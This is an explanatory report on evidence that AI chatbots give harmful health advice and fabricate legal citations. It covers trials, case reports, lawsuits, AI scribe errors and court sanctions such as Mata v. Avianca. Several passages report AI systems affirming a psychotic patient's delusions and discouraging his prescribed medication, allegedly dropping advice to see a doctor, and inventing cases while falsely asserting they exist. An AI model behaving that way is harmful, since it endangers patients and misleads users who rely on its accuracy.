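In one alarming example, two people working from the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, asked GPT-4o for advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The model told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested painkillers and rest in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong,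 study shows* (2026).

Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so the model was right to give it weight. Its mistake was to reassure the first person without asking, as a doctor would have, how the headache had started.

Some conversations went better. In one, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the participant guided it to the right conclusion. Another participant held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

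### Old models and pretend patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now badly out of date. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but those in the trial could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more knowledge alone wouldn't have closed most of the gap. Newer models would help if their replies included better questions and made the important point stand out more.

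Standard tests are a poor guide to how well chatbots help members of the public. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions, but real users who relied on them succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

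The other objection is that the participants were acting. They felt no pain or fear, they earned £2.25, and they may not have tried very hard. But they had a complete written description of their symptoms, which no real patient has. The control group was acting too, so acting is a better explanation for the low scores overall than for the difference between the groups. It could still explain some of that difference if imaginary symptoms are harder to describe to a chatbot than to type into a search engine.

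Google has since run a much larger trial with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and two of them used the standard questions that medical students learn. For the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider, the researchers compared it with the chatbot's list.

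The four versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists were less accurate than the chatbot, although they couldn't ask any questions. This is good evidence that when users leave out symptoms, a chatbot can fix the problem by asking about them.

The study by Breda and colleagues is weaker evidence that users would end up better off. They counted the chatbot as right if the true diagnosis was among its top five, but Bean's participants did badly at choosing from a list of suggestions. Breda and colleagues also did not measure what people decided to do about the chatbot's diagnosis. Every participant used some version of the chatbot, so there was no group with only a search engine.

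Another Google trial did find a benefit that users noticed. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of one designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, in an experiment offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. This use of a chatbot is less risky because a doctor sees the patient afterwards. But this trial had no group without AI either, and people who feel prepared do not necessarily make better decisions.

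A newer product can also give bad advice when the description is complete. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the 52% may no longer hold.

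None of these studies repeats Bean's comparison with a newer model. That comparison would be harder to make now because search engines often put an AI-written answer above their results, so a control group told to search as usual would see plenty of AI text.

### Bad communication is not fabrication

Suppose an elderly woman asks a chatbot about Somnarel, the fictional sleeping pill from the earlier example. If the chatbot invents a dose that is too high, it may harm her. She may come to just as much harm when everything it tells her is true, if she doesn't mention that she fell twice last month and it doesn't ask.

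Bean's trial is mostly about the second kind of harm. The transcripts contain some plain errors. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number, though the participants were all in the UK. But most of the failures the researchers describe came from symptoms that participants left out or good suggestions that they didn't use. Many of these participants would probably have reached the wrong answer even if the chatbot had never fabricated anything. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how often people believe fabrications. To measure that, researchers have to show people false statements and see whether they believe them.

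### Whether people can spot wrong advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate, about problems such as chest pain, rashes and heartburn. Participants' trust in the inaccurate answers was two points lower on a seven-point scale, but each of these still convinced at least one person.

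Participants were least likely to believe the false answer that heartburn should be ignored because it is "never dangerous", which 11% thought was accurate. They were most likely to believe the false answer that a headache with disturbed vision was probably just eye strain or dehydration. Some 36% thought this was accurate, and another 23% were neutral. This mistake is more plausible than the one about heartburn, and chatbots' real mistakes are usually plausible. Participants also rejected good advice, with 30% disagreeing with one of the accurate answers about a child with a high fever.

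These percentages are rough. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the answers and judged their accuracy themselves, without a clinician. They also showed everyone the answers in the same order, and participants only said what they would do.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers similar evidence from an even smaller study. Five physicians rated several chatbots' medical answers and found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, but ten laypeople rated all the chatbots about equally well.

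Tentative wording doesn't seem to warn people. Some answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study used words such as "probably", and others were firm. On the seven-point scale, average ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 for tentative answers and 4.0 to 5.8 for firm ones.

The survey's results on disclaimers are harder to interpret. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for answers without one. The 89% was for the heartburn answer, which most participants had also recognised as wrong, so they may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad. Since the researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, the survey can't separate their effects.

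Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot warnings in a randomised experiment with 500 participants, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Some participants saw a standard one-line disclaimer, and the others saw a series of cards describing particular risks. The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health reduced it further than general ones. On average, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who already knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence.

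Lower trust is useful only if people apply it to the wrong answers, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether they did. About half the time, Bean's participants made the opposite mistake and left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had named. A warning that made them doubt everything equally could have made this mistake more common.

Citations may make people trust wrong answers more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 doctors. When doctors were right and the chatbot was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought none of its sources supported the chatbot's answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source was supportive, so this doesn't isolate the effect of merely displaying a citation. Laypeople might be swayed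 at least as easily, since most are less able to judge a medical paper.

Opening the link would only partly protect patients. Even if the paper is genuine, they would still have to understand it well enough to notice if it doesn't support the advice.

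## What medical case reports and safety reports show

The participants in Bean's trial imagined their symptoms, but doctors have also published reports on real patients who took a chatbot's advice. These reports include test results and outcomes, but some omit the conversation, so it can be hard to tell what the chatbot wrote and how much it affected the patient.

### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

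A dedicated test put the patient's blood bromide at 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. High bromide makes the standard chloride test read falsely high, so his blood had seemed to contain far too much chloride. Bromide was a common ingredient in sedatives a century ago, and too much of it can cause psychosis.

As he recovered, the man said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, found only advice about cutting down on sodium, and decided to cut out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off the antipsychotic before he left, and was still well two weeks after discharge.

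The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They infer from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and suspect that the answer he read was about another use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The test makes the man's account plausible, but it can't show what he asked or whether he ignored a warning.

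If the doctors are right that the chatbot's answer was about cleaning, the chatbot may not have fabricated anything. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, and the answer may have left out that food is not one of them. A chemistry textbook would have confirmed that the replacement is possible.

### A day's delay after a warning sign of stroke

Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) treated a man in his 60s in Switzerland and reported his case in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*. The patient had kept his conversation with ChatGPT. He had recently had a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat, followed by a spell of double vision. The doctor who had done the procedure called it a harmless after-effect and told him to see a GP or go to the emergency department if it happened again.

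When it happened again, the man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation and save him the trip. He asked, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" GPT-3.5 answered that it was, and listed medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as possible causes. It told him to inform his doctor but added that the problem usually went away on its own. The published excerpt of the answer does not mention stroke.

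He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often precedes a stroke. Scans showed no sign of a stroke, his symptoms cleared up, and he went home two days later on different medication.

The title of Saenger and colleagues' paper attributes the delay to ChatGPT, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A doctor had reassured the man first, and both the doctor and the chatbot had told him to seek medical advice. Still, he called the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and found the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible, so that answer probably helped keep him at home.

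The wording of his question also made a reassuring answer more likely. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the same symptom could be a stroke, it said it could and told them not to delay seeking care. As with the headache scenario in Bean's trial, a small change in wording produced very different advice.

### A refused prescription

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had a much longer transcript. Their patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe that the experience had perfected his brain and that somebody should study it.

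When a patient asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused the drug partly because of that advice. The chatbot also made some sensible suggestions, such as getting enough sleep and not quitting his job without a plan.

Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he then agreed to take olanzapine. He improved over two weeks. Later, during a voluntary stay in a private hospital, he stopped taking the drug against medical advice, and his symptoms still went away.

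Shah and Morrin consider it speculative that the chatbot contributed to his illness, and think the drugs are a more likely cause. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger, because he cited its advice when he refused olanzapine. The refusal probably did little lasting harm, since he accepted the medication soon afterwards.

All three patients used models that are now obsolete. More recent lawsuits describe worse outcomes, but courts have not yet tested their claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). He alleges that the embolism followed ChatGPT's advice to stay largely immobile (MDLinx, *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026).

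EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT first told Winters to see a doctor, then dropped this advice in later conversations and suggested specific drugs. When he said his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly replied that most people wouldn't understand recalibrating his nervous system at home. OpenAI responded that its terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care.

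Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. If these cases go far enough to reveal the full conversations, they could provide better evidence than the bromide report.

### Errors in doctors' notes

AI-generated text can also harm patients who never use a chatbot. An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's note. It can get a word wrong in the transcript, such as the name of a drug, or summarise an accurate transcript incorrectly.

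SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example of the second kind of error. In a test consultation, a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. No patient was involved, but a doctor reading such a note later would have no reason to doubt it.

The example comes from a study by Sebastian Fox and three colleagues, who ran 142 consultations, 57 of them mock ones, through three commercial scribes. The study's title includes its main result, "one note in three". SmarterArticles stresses that this figure depends on how the researchers counted errors. A stray detail about a patient's holiday and a wrong dose are both errors, but only the wrong dose is dangerous.

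An error rate per note also sounds much worse than the equivalent rate per sentence. If each note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, a third of notes will contain at least one error when only about 1.3% of sentences are wrong. A company could therefore advertise its scribe as nearly 99% accurate even though one note in three needed correcting.

Errors also reach real records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients, found these errors. None of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who had agreed to AI transcription and later found a medical letter that falsely said she had taken the mushrooms. She caught the error because she read the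 letter and knew it was false. Another doctor reading it would not have known her history or what she had said at the appointment.

Leaving out a fact can do as much harm as inventing one. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which a model drafts a hospital discharge summary but omits that the doctors have stopped one of the patient's drugs. A busy junior doctor skims the summary and signs it. The patient's own doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient ends up back in hospital. Every step is ordinary, and the case meets all three conditions for a high-stakes setting.

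Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, think the risks are serious enough for patients to refuse AI scribes. Sandle (2026), in *AI scribes promise relief for clinicians*, argues that scribes can reduce doctors' workload and improve their interactions with patients if used properly. To choose between these positions, we would need to know how often doctors' own notes are wrong. Doctors who write up consultations from memory also forget things, so a scribe that made mistakes in a third of its notes could still be an improvement. It would be worse than doctors' own notes if it made fewer but more dangerous mistakes, or if doctors read its notes less carefully than they would write their own.

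### False statements in search summaries

People who avoid chatbots may still read AI-written medical advice when they search the web. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites an investigation by The Guardian into Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The newspaper found inaccurate and potentially harmful statements about pancreatic cancer and liver function tests, among other topics.

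Mistakes about test results are worrying because people often look up their results just after receiving them. If a summary gives the wrong normal range, someone with liver disease could decide that an abnormal result is fine and skip the follow-up appointment, without any doctor learning why.

The editorial does not mention what Google changed after the investigation. Removing or correcting the summary for one search would help people who type those words, but others may phrase the question differently and get a new summary with the same mistake. A fix would be convincing only if it had been tested on many wordings of the question, including the clumsy ones that worried people type.

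### How one false sentence could injure someone

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure and heart problems. ChatGPT confidently answered that the two did not interact.

The chatbot was wrong to say that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, so a patient who takes both at the usual doses can end up with too much verapamil in the blood. Their blood pressure can then fall dangerously low, and an elderly patient might faint and break a hip. The chatbot's answer gives patients no reason to suspect this danger, because "no interaction" is the correct answer for many other pairs of drugs.

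This was a test question, so nobody was hurt, but some people do act on such answers. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it. They also cite a study in which evaluators reviewed already risky chatbot answers about common drugs and judged that more than a fifth could cause severe harm or death. Because the answers were selected for risk, that share doesn't apply to chatbot answers about drugs in general.

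The Paxlovid test was published in 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that the free ones still give unsafe advice fairly often:

| | Liang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Shingles | Bacterial vaginosis |
| Answers tested | 230, from five chatbots | 305, from five chatbots |
| Judges | Five dermatologists | Five obstetrician-gynaecologists |
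| Unsafe or potentially unsafe | 28.7% | 10.2% |

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, used free accounts, including one for ChatGPT-5.5 Instant. They counted an answer as potentially unsafe if at least three of the five doctors judged it so because of an error or an important omission. Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, had the doctors discuss each disagreement until all five agreed, and did not automatically count minor omissions. These rules may explain the difference between the two rates as much as the diseases do.

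Neither rate measures how often people get hurt. The researchers deliberately included questions where bad advice would matter, and they asked each one once, without follow-up questions. Nobody acted on the answers. The studies also provide little evidence about the best models available to paying users. But many people use the free versions, and every chatbot tested in either study gave unsafe answers.

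### Who may be liable

In US law, drug companies generally have to warn doctors about a drug's risks, and doctors then have to warn their patients. Under this rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that has adequately warned the doctor has done its duty, and a patient whom the doctor failed to warn can sue the doctor for malpractice. Etkin and Joralemon argue that liability for AI advice depends on whether a doctor stands between the AI and the patient.

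If a hospital's software labels the combination of Paxlovid and verapamil safe and a doctor then prescribes both, the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the software's developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient, because the doctor is still supposed to exercise independent judgment. Some scholars doubt that it should, because a doctor can't properly judge the advice of a system whose reasoning is hidden.

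When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no doctor is involved, so this protection disappears. What replaces it is unsettled. Courts could apply strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, or require proof of negligence.

In an early ruling that favours patients, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim over defective design, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision, so other courts can still disagree. But the ruling suggests that OpenAI may need more than its terms of service to defeat a suit like Winters's.

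A patient would still have to show that the advice caused the injury, and a missing record of the conversation matters most for that proof. The man who ate bromide could prove that he was poisoned but would have trouble proving what ChatGPT had told him.

Etkin and Joralemon think the more urgent question is what doctors must ask their patients. Malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably careful doctor. If patients commonly take drug advice from chatbots, they argue, a careful doctor may have to ask about it. US hospital safety standards already require clinicians to ask about everything a patient takes, including supplements, which would cover the bromide. They do not fully cover a drug the patient is only considering, a diagnosis a chatbot has suggested, or a prescription the patient has stopped on a chatbot's advice. The epilepsy lawsuit alleges harm from stopping a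 prescription in this way.

They suggest the simple step of asking every patient whether they have used a chatbot for advice about their medications or symptoms, and recording the reasons for accepting or rejecting that advice. Patients may seldom volunteer this information. In a survey of nearly 1,700 US doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that chatbot advice gives doctors a new duty to ask about it, even though patients have brought in advice from websites for decades without creating one. Their reasons are that a chatbot tailors its advice to the patient, tends to agree with them and can sound like a doctor. They add that patients resist correction of advice they obtained themselves, but cite no study for this. They also cite no case in which a court has held a doctor liable for failing to ask, so the duty is a prediction for now.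 Doctors could eventually also be liable for failing to consult an AI tool that would have caught their mistake.

### Who counts these harms

The bromide report describes how a question about salt led to a stay in a psychiatric ward, but a case report can't show how common such harm is. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, OpenAI says over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed each week, there would be about 12,000 cases a year. If the rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about 120. A handful of published reports is compatible with either figure.

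A single case also cannot show how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. The Swiss patient might have stayed at home anyway, because his doctor had also called his symptoms harmless. Some patients would have done worse without a chatbot. OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026) describes Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff whose doctors had misdiagnosed her for years. ChatGPT suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia, a rare inherited disease, and a genetic test confirmed it. Weighing cases like hers against the injuries would require comparing similar patients with and without chatbots.

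Her story appears in the OECD's AI incident monitor even though, by the monitor's own explanation, the AI did not cause harm. The monitor also includes *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (OECD, 2025), about Warren Tierney, an Irish father who put off seeing a doctor about a sore throat after ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely. Months later, doctors found late-stage oesophageal cancer. AI writes the monitor's summaries and its explanations of why each case qualifies. Counting the entries would therefore not show how many people chatbots have injured, even among the cases that reach the monitor.

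The AI Incident Database, which reprints the bromide report, accepts submissions from the public. It is useful for finding cases, but it too depends on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to a chatbot and reporting it, so it misses many cases. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Michigan Public (2026) about a patient whom AI had advised to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for testicular cancer. Wachter thought the drug probably wouldn't hurt the patient, but going without proper treatment would. If such a patient died, the death certificate would probably list cancer as the cause without mentioning the chatbot.

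No official system appears to count all of these injuries. Regulators usually require manufacturers to report serious incidents involving medical devices, but those rules mostly don't cover general-purpose chatbots, and they didn't cover the scribes that Healthwatch examined. A hospital that discovers a scribe's mistake may well log it as an ordinary error in the notes, without mentioning the software. The question that Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask could also help track these injuries, if hospitals recorded the answers alongside patients' outcomes.

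## What court records show

One researcher has collected more than 2,300 court decisions about AI fabrications, while nobody counts the injuries that follow a chatbot's medical advice. Some of the decisions name the lawyer, quote the prompts and describe the lawyer's excuses.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit him and injured his knee during a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Avianca had been in bankruptcy, so Mata's lawyers looked for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline.

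Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised for about 30 years but only in state courts. His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) writes that Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", it made them up.

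Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing. He later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

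Castel couldn't find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca asked for more time and lied that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, and attached text that ChatGPT had supplied as excerpts from the decisions.

One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision carries the names of real judges and the docket number of an unrelated case. It cites other invented cases, along with several real ones that do not support its argument. Another of the decisions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

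At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The chatbot replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. His affidavit of 25 May implied that this answer had misled him before he submitted the cases. In June he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened penalties in May, by which time he already suspected the case was fake. Castel did not decide which version was true, but he treated the change in Schwartz's story as evidence of bad faith.

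Schwartz's May affidavit, filed ten weeks after Avianca's warning, was the first admission that ChatGPT had invented the cases. He wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research, but later conceded that he had done no other substantial research. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

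Castel dismissed Mata's suit the same day because it was filed too late. The law was against Mata, so he would probably have lost even with an honest brief. That may be part of the reason the chatbot fabricated so much, since there may be no real cases that support a bad argument.

The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, but they caught the mistake and corrected it.

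### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting decisions like this one in April 2025. He publishes a running total in *AI Hallucination Cases*, which MPR News (2025) reported a few months later. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries in October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest figure.

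| Date | Decisions worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | MPR News |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, and if the decision discusses the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, but he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He doesn't try to list every false citation or every use of AI in court.

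The database therefore can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications. For that, we would need to know how many filings people write with AI and how many fabrications in those filings nobody noticed. The total also depends on where Charlotin can search. On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions came from the United States, but he told Robert that his coverage there is especially strong because court information is easier to get.

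The total also includes many entries that record only a warning, so it is not a count of penalties. Vaquill found 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some of those sums covered the other side's legal costs. Among 50 consecutive entries from January 2026 in Charlotin's list, 18 mention a warning and four mention an order to pay money.

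People without lawyers account for 885 of the US entries, more than lawyers do. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally lists 64 of 100 entries under self-represented people and 18 under lawyers and their firms. As Lee points out, these figures don't show which group makes more mistakes. We don't know how many people in either group use chatbots, and judges may check briefs from people without lawyers more suspiciously than briefs from lawyers.

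Court records don't always show whether AI produced an invented citation. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two invented cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court didn't determine their origin. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) notes that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident.

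New cases now seem to be arriving more slowly. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure will grow, because the quarter isn't over and decisions take time to reach the database. Still, the running total grew by about five decisions a day between mid-May and 10 October, and by three to four a day after that.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which fits the laboratory results on invented legal authorities. He also told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem, "all things considered". American courts receive millions of cases each year, so 1,492 is very few by comparison. But in 2025 Charlotin suspected there were many more cases than he had found.

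The decline may also partly reflect a change in the kind of error. In a February 2026 opinion quoted by AEI, a federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to catch than an invented case, which isn't in any database. If chatbots invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the number of decisions could fall faster than the number of bad briefs.

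### The duty to check

American lawyers had to check their citations before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a federal civil case, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that a fake opinion is not "existing law". A lawyer who keeps relying on a brief after learning that it is wrong can also break the rule. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

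In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its existing ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. According to Vaquill, managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI under the opinion, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might take this to mean that a product made for lawyers needs only a light check.

In *United States v. Farris*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. The judges wrote that the risk of error remains even with tools "sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of hallucination by legal research systems that use retrieval.

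Other tools sold to lawyers also appear in Charlotin's data. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also found Grammarly among the tools, which many people use just to correct their writing.

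We can't tell from these numbers which tools are safest, because we don't know how many lawyers use each one. A lawyer in trouble also has a reason to name a respectable product. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit case about the conduct of credit reporting companies, the lawyer named two legal research services among her sources, and the court didn't determine what had produced the errors.

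Some courts have written the duty to check citations into new rules. Florida's 2026 rule, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule clearly requires them to check that each authority exists, but whether they must also check that it supports the claim it is cited for depends on how judges read "accurately".

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that the court decided against this in 2024 because it thought the existing rules were enough. *Mata* supports that view. LoDuca had already sworn that his filing was true without opening any of the cases it cited, and a second signature probably wouldn't have made him more careful. A certificate might do more for people without lawyers,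 who may never have heard of Rule 11.

Courts can also require certificates only from people who have already made the mistake. In *Parker v. Labat*, a federal judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every future filing in that court a sworn statement that the lawyer had personally checked each citation and quotation.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), England's High Court dealt with a barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and given an untrue account of it. They referred her to her regulator and warned that lawyers who file false citations could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

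### What lawyers pay, and why owning up helps

In *Fletcher*, the lawyer filed a reply brief with 21 errors, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). When the judges asked her about them, she gave answers they considered evasive and misleading. They fined her $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming".

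*LNU v. Blanche* led to a harsher penalty. Two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, represented a family before the Ninth Circuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, We're Having a Hard Time Believing That* (2025) reports that their opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*. The brief also attributed quotations to real opinions that didn't contain them. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) records that the lawyers blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI could have been the cause.

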